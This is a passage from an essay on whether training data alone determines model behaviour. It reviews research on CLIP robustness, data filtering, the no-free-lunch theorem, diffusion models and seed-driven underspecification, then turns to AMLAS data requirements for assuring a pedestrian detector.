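The language-model experiments used an approach from research on image classifiers. OpenAI trained CLIP, a family of models, on 400 million web images with captions. CLIP was unusually robust to distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs collected by a similar process, while CLIP lost 6. Many people suspected that CLIP was more robust because it learned from language.

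Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on the new photographs than ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. For example, if ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the new photographs, and another model scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new photographs, its effective robustness is six points. The measure compares models with equal ImageNet accuracy because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the new photographs too.

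Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained the same type of image network on them twice, once with the captions and once with ordinary class labels. The captions made the models no more robust. They then used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that were known to produce robust CLIP models. On these they trained a model that learned mainly from the images and used the captions only to produce labels by simple word-matching. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet against CLIP's 37.9%, and its effective robustness was similar. They concluded that the choice of training images explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

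The number of images didn't explain the robustness, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Similarly, training a pedestrian detector on twice as many daytime photographs would presumably make it more accurate by day but no more robust at night, because night-time robustness would require different photographs.

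How the model learned affected its accuracy more than its robustness. When Fang and colleagues kept the same images but replaced the photographers' captions with a stock phrase naming the object, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, while effective robustness stayed the same.

### Fitting the results together

The algorithm seems mostly to determine how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, while the data mostly determines how well a model with that loss performs on other tasks. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to reach a given loss on one kind of text, so only algorithms could contribute. Patel and Han measured performance on tasks, where a better corpus helps a model even if its loss is no lower. Part of the disagreement over which matters more therefore comes from measuring different things.

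Two papers from 2026 support this division. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* finds that changing the optimiser affects the loss much as changing the amount of training text does, while changing the architecture acts like changing the number of parameters. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compares models that read the same text many times with models that also read paraphrases of it. On each benchmark, both kinds of model, from 14 million to 600 million parameters, fall on a single curve relating validation loss to performance. The paraphrases, though technically new data, evidently weren't different enough to move the curve.

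This conclusion is weaker than Betker's. Two models at the same point on a curve have the same average loss but can get different questions wrong. Data and algorithms are also harder to separate in reinforcement learning, where the algorithm affects which data the policy collects.

### Learning more from the same data

If performance depended only on the data, the same dataset would always produce equally good models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computation. The usual approach of training larger models and repeating the text stopped helping once the models began to overfit, or learn accidental details of the text.

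Kim and colleagues found that two old techniques helped a great deal. The first was weight decay, which keeps parameters small and worked best at up to 30 times the usual setting. The second was ensembling, which meant training several models from different random starting points and combining their predictions. They estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two techniques together. That figure is a projected limit for ever larger models and ensembles, but much of the benefit is available in practice. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

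In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) extended this work, training a model of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saving a model at the end of each cycle. After the first few cycles, each model learned from its predecessor's predictions as well as from the text. A final step determined how much each saved model counted in the combined prediction. The result was as good as their reference method would have achieved with about 12.9 times as much text. For an ordinary ensemble of eight models, the equivalent figure was about 10 times, so most of the gain came simply from combining models.

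Another approach is to generate more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had an existing language model rewrite each document up to 32 times, which helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting explanations between the parts of a document, to make one very long document, raised this to 1.80 times. The rewriting model, Llama 3.1, had learned from far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the improvement may come from Llama's training data, although the researchers give reasons to think that this isn't the whole explanation.

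The factor of thirteen is about as large as the gain that Patel and Han attribute to six years of better data, and the factor of five is larger than the gain they attribute to better recipes. However, they measured savings in computation, while these factors measure savings in text. Both factors also come from training on small datasets with a lot of computation, which is unlike how developers train the largest language models. But many safety-critical projects may face similar conditions, with real examples that are expensive and scarce. In those projects, the choice of algorithm could matter more than the slogan suggests.

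### When better data helps

Careful selection of training text can improve performance. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter model trained on its filtered and rebalanced web text, at the trillion-token scale, consistently beat models trained on well-known filtered corpora such as FineWeb and DCLM. The difference was largest on hard reasoning tasks.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that the advantage of filtered data can disappear. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered text, however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text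 eventually gave better results than all five. Adding documents with their words in random order also improved some of the larger models, presumably because the model could still learn which words tend to occur together.

Banko and Brill found that the best algorithm depends on how much data there is, and the best data in turn depends on the size of the model and how long it trains. A claim that a dataset is good is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both. In practice, filtering will probably remain useful for a long time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, nearly 80 million times the computation that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023.

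Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish two possible benefits of selecting training data. Advancement means the model reaches a better final result, and acceleration means it reaches the same result with fewer examples. They argue that advancement is possible only if the original training data differs from the target data, on which the model will be judged. If the two match, training on the original data already minimises the loss that people care about, so with enough examples no other selection can do better.

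Their experiments with language models are consistent with this. When the target had the same mix of text as the original training data, five published methods for adjusting the mix did no better, within random variation, than using equal parts of everything. The methods still changed what the models were good at. One made the model considerably better at predicting general web text but worse at predicting computer code, while average performance barely changed.

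This seems to conflict with the result on filtering, because filtering eventually stopped helping even though Mohri and colleagues judged their models on cleaner text than the unfiltered web. The explanation is probably that a large model can distinguish junk from ordinary text and learn both. It can't do this if the bad examples look just like good ones. Mohri and colleagues mention that false statements resembling reliable text could still do harm. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent would be ordinary street images in which someone forgot to draw a box around a pedestrian, and a bigger network wouldn't necessarily make up for the missing boxes.

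Wang and colleagues also propose a cheap check to run before spending money on data selection. The developer trains a model once on the original data, then compares its loss on that data with its loss on the target data, correcting for the fact that some text is harder to predict. A clear difference suggests that better-chosen data could raise the best performance the model can reach. They caution that a difference near zero doesn't prove that the data matches, since an average loss can hide a mismatch. If one target image in ten thousand shows a person in a wheelchair and none of the training images do, the average loss will hardly change.

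## Can the same data produce models that behave differently?

Betker claimed that a model's dataset determines its behaviour and that nothing else does. Taken literally, this can't be right, and an example small enough to check by hand shows why. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine learning to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured and whether it reeks. That makes 2³ = 8 possible bowls. Suppose the training data covers six of them, none of them tasty, and that the two missing bowls are both hot and bright. Four functions agree with all six examples:

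| Bowl | Function A | Function B | Function C | Function D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The six in the training data | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Hot, bright, no smell | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Hot, bright, reeking | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

All four functions fit the six examples equally well, so the examples give no reason to choose one over another, but a learning algorithm still has to choose. Whichever function it picks, it gets both missing bowls right if that function is the true one, one right if either of two others is true, and neither right if the last is true. Averaged over the four possibilities, it gets one of the two bowls right, the same as tossing a coin for each.

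In general, with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m labelled examples, k^(n−m) functions fit the examples perfectly. That is 2² functions for the oatmeal and unimaginably many for camera frames of six million numbers each. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that this limits every algorithm that uses only the training data, however well it fits that data.

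### Why learning works anyway

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this kind of count into the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem considers all possible target functions, meaning all the ways the correct answers could be arranged, and gives each the same weight. Averaged over all of them, every learning algorithm has the same error on inputs outside its training data, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds does as well, on average, as one that continues the pattern.

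The theorem is true because it weights all target functions equally. If they are all equally likely, each unseen answer is a separate toss of a fair coin, and the answers already seen carry no information about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has given a good reason to assume all target functions are equally likely, and that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

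Data from real problems is more regular than a series of coin tosses. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure a dataset's regularity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Among all possible sequences of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 have a program even 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. But Goldblum and colleagues were able to compress the labels of standard image collections a great deal using trained networks.

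Neural networks also seem biased towards regular answers. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of airline-delay and click data into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, were biased towards simple sequences.

This supports part of the slogan. If most real problems share some structure, one algorithm that prefers simple functions can do well on many of them, so engineers don't need a new algorithm for each. But the algorithm does well only because its inductive bias suits those problems. In the oatmeal example, only that bias determines what the model predicts for a hot, bright bowl. A bias towards simplicity would presumably favour "never tasty", which is wrong if hot, bright oatmeal is the exception. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about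 the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives a formula in which performance depends on how well the algorithm is aligned with the target functions that actually occur.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest thinking of many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a set of candidate functions that somebody has chosen. Theorists can then prove that an algorithm does well relative to the candidates, but somebody still has to defend the choice of candidates, which is manageable when they are, say, all straight lines.

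### Fitting the data is not enough

The set of candidate functions for a neural network excludes very little. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A picture of a frog might now have the label "truck". They trained several standard networks on these labels without changing any settings, and the networks learned them almost perfectly. A larger network learned 95% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

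These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, from runs without any of the usual techniques for preventing overfitting:

| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | correct | 100% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | correct | 100% | 52.39% |
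| Plain network, three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10.48% |

All five models fit their training data perfectly, yet their accuracy on new images ranges from about 10%, the same as guessing, to 86%. The two Inception models, at either end of that range, differ only in their training labels, so the gap between them comes from the data. But Inception and the plain network, which has slightly more parameters, differ in accuracy by 33 percentage points even though they learned from the same photographs with the same correct labels.

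The result also ruled out the usual explanations of why networks generalise. A network that can memorise random labels can represent very complicated functions, so a limit to fairly simple functions can't explain generalisation. Techniques such as weight decay, which were thought to keep networks simple, don't explain it either, because Inception lost only about three points of accuracy when Zhang and colleagues switched them off. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses the finding under the heading "The generalization puzzle".

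The way training searches for parameters is probably part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues analysed linear models, where many parameter settings can fit the data perfectly, and showed that the standard optimiser ends at a setting with small parameters, even though the objective does not favour them. An assessor who examines only the data and the objective would miss this tendency.

### Image generators that draw the same picture

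Many functions fit the data, but training may nearly always find the same one. The best evidence comes from diffusion models, a type of image generator that Betker also mentioned. In training, engineers add random noise to images, and the network learns to estimate the originals. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Two separately trained networks can start from the same noise, but there is no obvious reason for them to produce the same picture.

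Models trained on the same data often behave similarly. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that models with different architectures and training procedures produce nearly identical images when trained on the same dataset. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports similar consistency across versions of Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model.

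Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained two networks on separate sets of celebrity face photographs, with no photographs in common. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face from the same noise, and that face didn't resemble any in either set. So which photographs were used hardly mattered, as long as there were enough from the same source.

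Kadkhodaie and colleagues attributed much of this result to the networks' inductive biases. In principle, the number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution of images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so 100,000 photographs should be far too few. The researchers found that the networks remove noise by keeping wave-like patterns that follow the contours in an image, which suits photographs. When they trained networks on artificial images for which some of these patterns were unhelpful, the networks still partly kept them, so this tendency can't have come entirely from the data.

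Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation that relies more on the data. They trained two architectures, one convolutional and one a transformer, on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. They compared the results with the simplest possible denoiser, a linear one, which can learn only two things about a dataset: the average image μ, and the covariance Σ, which records how pixels vary together. For this denoiser they could write the final image as a formula:

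final image = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ²I)^(−½) (starting noise − μ)

Here σ is the strength of the starting noise and I is the identity matrix. The covariance Σ describes the main ways faces differ, such as having a darker or lighter background. When σ is large, starting noise that lies one standard deviation towards "darker" produces a face with a background about one standard deviation darker than average. Two large random samples of faces have almost the same μ and Σ, so they give almost the same picture.

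The linear denoiser's images looked quite similar to those from the real networks. Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by dividing the faces so that the two sets differed in their average or variation, and the networks then agreed much less. This is good evidence that shared statistics are a large part of the cause, although they don't explain everything. Images closer to the linear prediction tended to be more consistent between networks, but the correlation was only 0.24.

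Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, started from a different puzzle. A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly could only ever output copies of its training images. Anything new that it draws must come from failing to reach that minimum. Kamb and Ganguli traced the failure to two limits of convolutional networks:

- Locality means that the network decides how to change each pixel by looking only at a small patch around it.
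- Shift symmetry means that moving the input a few pixels to the left moves the output by the same amount, so the network doesn't know where in the image a patch belongs.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under each limit. With shift symmetry alone, it can produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch has to stay in its original position. With both, it can put any patch anywhere, producing a mosaic. Their equations involve no trained network and have only one setting to calibrate, which varies over the denoising process. On four datasets, the equations predicted the individual images that real convolutional networks generated, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The theory also explains why these models generate people with too many limbs, since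 each patch is too small to include all of a person's limbs.

For networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of an image, the figure fell to about 0.77. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, the physicist Giulio Biroli said the theory was a very important part of the story but "not the whole story".

If Kamb and Ganguli are right, two networks may produce the same image partly because they share the same limits. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, dispute where the locality comes from. They show that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolution built in, is also local, because nearby pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. On specialised datasets, the pattern of locality changes drastically. They conclude that the architecture's main role is to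 capture patterns already in the data.

Lukoianov and colleagues make a good case that the data shapes which pixels a network uses. But the data can't be the only cause of the new images, because the function that fits the data best is the one that copies it. Something else has to stop the network from learning that function, whether it is convolution, limited size or the way training searches for a solution. Even the linear denoiser produces new faces only because it is restricted to linear functions.

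The agreement between models also has limits. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the experiment with two sets of 100,000 faces but started from images with only a little noise, and the two models' outputs diverged. The models therefore seem to share the overall structure of a face more than its details. Some of the similarity may also come from how images are generated. Many diffusion models add fresh noise at every step, and *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) finds that two models trained on only 500 images each can produce highly similar images if they receive the same fresh noise. The similarity disappears when the noise differs.

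### The same training, different failures

Someone assessing a pedestrian detector needs to know whether two detectors that do equally well on ordinary test images will also behave alike in fog. The most important evidence comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

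Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so one would expect every well-trained model to make the same mistake. When a process is underspecified, the training data doesn't favour the mistake over the correct rule, so some models may learn the mistake and others the correct rule.

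One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 a day, β = 0.4 with D = 5 fits the data as well as β = 0.25 with D = 20. In the first case about 15% of the population is infectious at the peak, and in the second about 48%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so there was no error in the data or the equations. Forecasts that fitted the early cases equally well differed by orders of magnitude at the peak, depending on the value of D from which the optimiser started.

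For neural networks, the researchers trained the same model several times and changed only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. The software uses this number to generate its random choices, such as the starting parameters. They checked that the models scored about the same on ordinary held-out data, then stress-tested them with unusual inputs.

In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of a much larger classifier, BiT, all starting from one network that had already learned from a collection of 300 million images. The stress tests included corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

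| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. One copy might recognise 22% of the pixelated images and another 17%, and their scores on the ordinary test didn't usefully predict which would do better. The copies varied much less on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, so underspecification doesn't affect every unusual condition equally.

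Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet's unusual photographs, but any two of them gave different answers for 51% of the images. On ordinary images of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on 24%. More data and a bigger model reduced these figures to 25% and 9% for BiT.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical systems intended for real use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease did about equally well on images from familiar types of camera, but their performance varied more on a type missing from the training data. Two of the copies gave about equally trustworthy confidence scores on the four familiar types, but one's scores were clearly less trustworthy than the other's on the fifth. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions also varied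 in accuracy on particular skin types. This evidence is weaker, because chance could explain most of the variation, except perhaps for one skin type.

Another experiment used BERT, an early transformer for text. The researchers pretrained it five times, then made 20 versions of each pretrained model by training it further to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test. They then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models could do the task well without relying much on the stereotype, and the random seed strongly influenced how much they relied on it.

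The actual dataset didn't determine the model's behaviour. A defender of the slogan could accept this and reply that the data was incomplete, and that adding images from the fifth camera would have fixed the problem. D'Amour and colleagues hold a similar view, blaming a lack of information in the training data. But this remedy helps only engineers who know which camera is missing.

Always using the same seed wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would pick one of the possible models arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress test result as a fact about one trained model, not about its architecture or learning algorithm. For the same reason, it isn't a fact about the dataset. If a carmaker retrains its detector on the same images, the old model's results in fog may not apply to the new one. Some of the equally accurate models did well on the stress tests, so engineers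 may be able to look for such models without giving up ordinary accuracy.

### Language models since 2025

Because training a large language model is expensive, researchers have mostly repeated the training of small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text, but runs of the same size had different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and how the text was shuffled into batches. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

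The individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, two models with that score agree on roughly five questions in eight. Models this small have to guess a lot, so larger ones may well agree more.

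*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the same runs to track how agreement develops, comparing the probabilities the models gave to each possible next token. The models quickly became more alike while learning how common each word is, then less alike as they began to use context, even though all of them were still improving. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. On rare words, the models agreed less at the end of training than before it began. Greater size therefore seems to bring models closer together, as Betker's claim would suggest, but agreement is worst where there are few examples.

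The seed can also determine whether a model has an ability at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, models of the same size mostly either succeed or fail, with few in between. Larger models are more likely to succeed, so the average score rises with size, but that average may not be close to any actual model's score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces these jumps in ability to the moment in training when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to for the task.

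*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes a check on a larger, three-billion-parameter model trained with three random seeds. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of general tasks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that such differences remain after safety training, in how models respond to prompts meant to get them to answer requests they should refuse.

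## What has to be shown about the training data in supervised learning?

If the slogan's third claim is right, training data does the job of a specification in ordinary software. For a pedestrian detector trained on 100,000 street images, somebody would then have to check that the images cover the situations in which the detector will be used, contain no mistakes and describe what people want.

But a checker needs something to compare the images with. In AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, Hawkins and colleagues have engineers write down what the data must contain before anyone collects it. Like Ashmore and colleagues, they describe data as encoding the requirements, but their engineers judge the images against a written document and that document against the hazards. The images are therefore at most the lowest layer of the specification.

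### From a hazard to a list of images

The data stage is the third of six stages in AMLAS. By the time it starts, engineers have turned the system-level requirement about people near a crossing into requirements on the model. Besides the limit on box size, Hawkins and colleagues suggest a performance requirement that the detector should identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 93%. Robustness requirements set the conditions in which the performance has to hold. For example, the detector must work throughout a defined range of lighting and identify people whatever their pose towards the camera.

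Engineers derive the data requirements from these. They list the "dimensions of variation" that the robustness requirements mention, such as lighting and pose, and ask for images that cover each one. For lighting, they ask for images taken at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting. They also write a report explaining why data that meets the data requirements would be good enough to develop a safe model.

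This is a good time to decide whether someone in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. A team can write a one-sentence answer and show it to disability groups, lawyers and the people designing the brakes.

AMLAS sorts data requirements into four kinds:

| Property | What engineers have to show | Example for the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The images match the conditions of use | The camera sits where it will sit on the car, which rules out aerial views |
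| Completeness | The images cover the listed dimensions of variation | All times of day and four kinds of lighting |
| Accuracy | The labels and other added information are correct | Labellers mark the edge of each pedestrian closest to the roadway |
| Balance | Each kind of image has a suitable share of the data | Enough images at each level of occlusion, meaning how much of the object something else hides |

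The accuracy example comes from a requirement to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. Because a pedestrian has width, two careful labellers could reasonably mark the same person in places half a metre apart. A rule about which edge to mark removes that ambiguity, including for people partly behind a parked car.

To be relevant, training data must match the equipment the system will be used with, as well as the scenery. For a medical system meant for British hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues would require X-rays from the types of machine those hospitals use, because other machines process images differently. Equipment mattered for D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease models, whose performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

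A dataset can look balanced in one respect and be badly unbalanced in another. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Someone had to think of counting men and women to find this imbalance, because counting sick and healthy patients would not have revealed it.

### Counting rare combinations

Completeness is the hardest of the four properties to show, because conditions combine. Suppose a car collects 100,000 images of pedestrians at random. Suppose also that 10% of the images are from the night, 10% are from rainy weather, 5% show a partly hidden pedestrian and 0.1% show someone using a wheelchair. If these conditions are independent, their shares multiply:

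| Images that show | Share of all images | Expected number in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wheelchair user | 0.1% | 100 |
| … at night | 0.01% | 10 |
| … at night, in rain | 0.001% | 1 |
| … at night, in rain, partly hidden | 0.00005% | 0.05 |

An expected number of 0.05 means there is roughly a 5% chance of having even one image that combines all four conditions. Each condition looks well covered on its own, with 10,000 night images, 10,000 rainy ones, 5,000 partly hidden pedestrians and 100 wheelchair users, so an assessor who checks the dimensions one at a time would find nothing wrong.

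Collecting more images at random is a slow way to fix this, because the car would need two million to expect a single example of all four conditions. Testing requires more than one example. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 93% of people in these conditions, engineers would need 42 cases without a miss, because a detector that finds only 93% would pass 42 in a row just under 5% of the time. At the natural rate, collecting 42 cases would take 84 million images. The cases also need to show different people in different places, since successive frames of one person crossing the road are nearly identical.

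The independence assumption is there only to simplify the arithmetic. Hawkins and colleagues point out that dimensions of variation are not independent. If wheelchair users avoid going out on wet nights, the true number is even lower than 0.05. If rain makes people shelter behind things, the number could be higher. An engineer who has real counts for pairs of conditions should use them.

A requirement of 93% overall doesn't protect these groups, since a detector can meet it while missing every wheelchair user. Somebody has to decide which groups and conditions need their own figure, because that can't be determined from the images.

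AMLAS checks completeness by dividing each dimension into categories and looking for empty combinations. In one example, a system has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The check might find that the data has no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Engineers then either fill the gap or explain why it doesn't matter. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't have complete data, so the argument for completeness depends a good deal on these explanations.

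The grid's usefulness also depends on its categories. Adding one more dimension with ten values, such as the background behind the sign, would raise the total to 168,560. Fog varies continuously, and a boundary between "light" and "heavy" fog could put two very different images into the same box. AMLAS therefore calls for an argument about where the boundaries lie. If nobody lists a dimension, such as whether a pedestrian has fallen, the grid has no empty box to show that the data is missing.

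### Staged and simulated images

Engineers can get the missing images much faster by collecting them deliberately. They could ask wheelchair users to cross a wet test track at night behind a parked car, and have 42 different scenes within days. This would provide enough images, but the safety case would then need new claims.

The first concerns realism. People who know they are being filmed may cross the road differently, and a test track has no shop windows or oncoming headlights. AMLAS allows engineers to use data from a setting that differs from the real one if they record and justify the difference. In one of its examples, the video comes from an experimental car that handles differently from the planned one, and the engineers assume that the difference in handling doesn't affect how well a model can predict the distance to the vehicle ahead.

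Another claim concerns proportions, because the images no longer reflect how often things happen on the road. Say a detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night. If one pedestrian in ten appears at night, it finds 97.1% overall. On a test set that is half day and half night, it finds 89.5%. Only the first figure estimates performance on the road. Engineers can calculate it from the balanced set only if they know the true share of night-time pedestrians, so they need evidence for that share too.

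Some scenes are too dangerous to stage, such as Hawkins and colleagues' example of a young child running in front of a fast car. Engineers can instead alter existing images or generate new ones, which AMLAS calls augmentation. The simplest kind needs little justification. If a chest X-ray classifier must handle images rotated by up to 15 degrees, engineers can rotate each X-ray in one-degree steps and move the labels to match. Changing the lighting in a photograph of an object is more doubtful, so engineers must justify that the simulated lighting is close enough to real lighting.

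A full driving simulator can produce the wheelchair user, the rain, the darkness and the parked car in any number, and it can label them perfectly because the software sets the position of every object. The engineers then have to justify using the simulator. AMLAS calls for them to record its settings so that others can reproduce the data, and notes that the simulator itself may need separate approval, as some software tools do in aviation. They also have to identify where the simulation differs from reality and show that none of the differences matters for building a safe system.

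That last claim is difficult to support because a neural network may respond to details that a person wouldn't notice. Hawkins and colleagues describe a dataset in which most of the hazardous scenes come from a simulator and most of the ordinary ones from real cameras. The simulated images contain small artefacts and the real ones contain sensor noise, and a model may fit these instead of the features that make a scene hazardous. In the worst case, it could learn to classify rendered images as hazardous. If all the wheelchair users in a training set came from a simulator, a detector could do very well on simulated wheelchairs and badly on real ones.

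One sensible check is to collect a modest number of real images of wheelchair users at night, recreate the scenes in the simulator, and compare the detector's results on the two sets. Similar results would be good evidence that simulated images can stand in for real ones in those scenes. Extending that conclusion to the four-way combination, for which there may be no real images, would still depend on an argument about how the simulator models rain.

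### When the labels are wrong

If the data is the specification, a wrong label is an error in the specification. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which a model examined retinal scans. Three specialists had labelled each scan by majority vote. When the same specialists instead discussed their disagreements until they settled on a label, the same model's apparent errors fell by 30%.

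That figure measures how much labels can change an error count, not the share of labels that are wrong. It still shows that careful experts' labels can be poor enough to distort a safety figure substantially. A requirement such as "at least 93% accuracy" means little unless it also specifies how people produce the labels.

In Krause's case, bad labels made the model look worse than it was. They can also make a model look better, which is more dangerous. For example, a set of night-time test images might show 10,000 pedestrians, of whom the labellers overlook 200 in dark clothes. If the detector misses 400 people, including those 200, it finds 96% of all the pedestrians. But the test counts only the 9,800 with labels, and the detector finds 9,600 of those, so its measured score is 98% and half of its misses are not counted. This happens whenever the people who are hard for the model to see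 are also hard for the labellers to see, which seems quite likely at night.

AMLAS suggests several ways to support a claim that labels are accurate. Engineers can examine the labelling process, for example by requiring three people to agree on each label in satellite images of bush fires. Experts can check a random sample of the labels. Engineers can also combine different sources of data, so that a fault in one sensor doesn't affect all the data.

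Three labellers looking at the same dark image may all miss a person in dark clothes, so their agreement wouldn't help. For people nobody can see in the image, a second sensor that measures distance, or a staged scene where the engineers know who stood where, would be more useful than another labeller. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the overall error rate is very probably below 1%. But that sample would contain only 0.3 wheelchair users on average, so the expert would need to sample rare groups separately.

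### Keeping some images from the developers

AMLAS calls for three separate datasets. Developers use the development data to train models and choose between them. They use the internal test data to check the model they have built. When they think it is ready, a separate team tests it on the verification data, which the developers have never seen.

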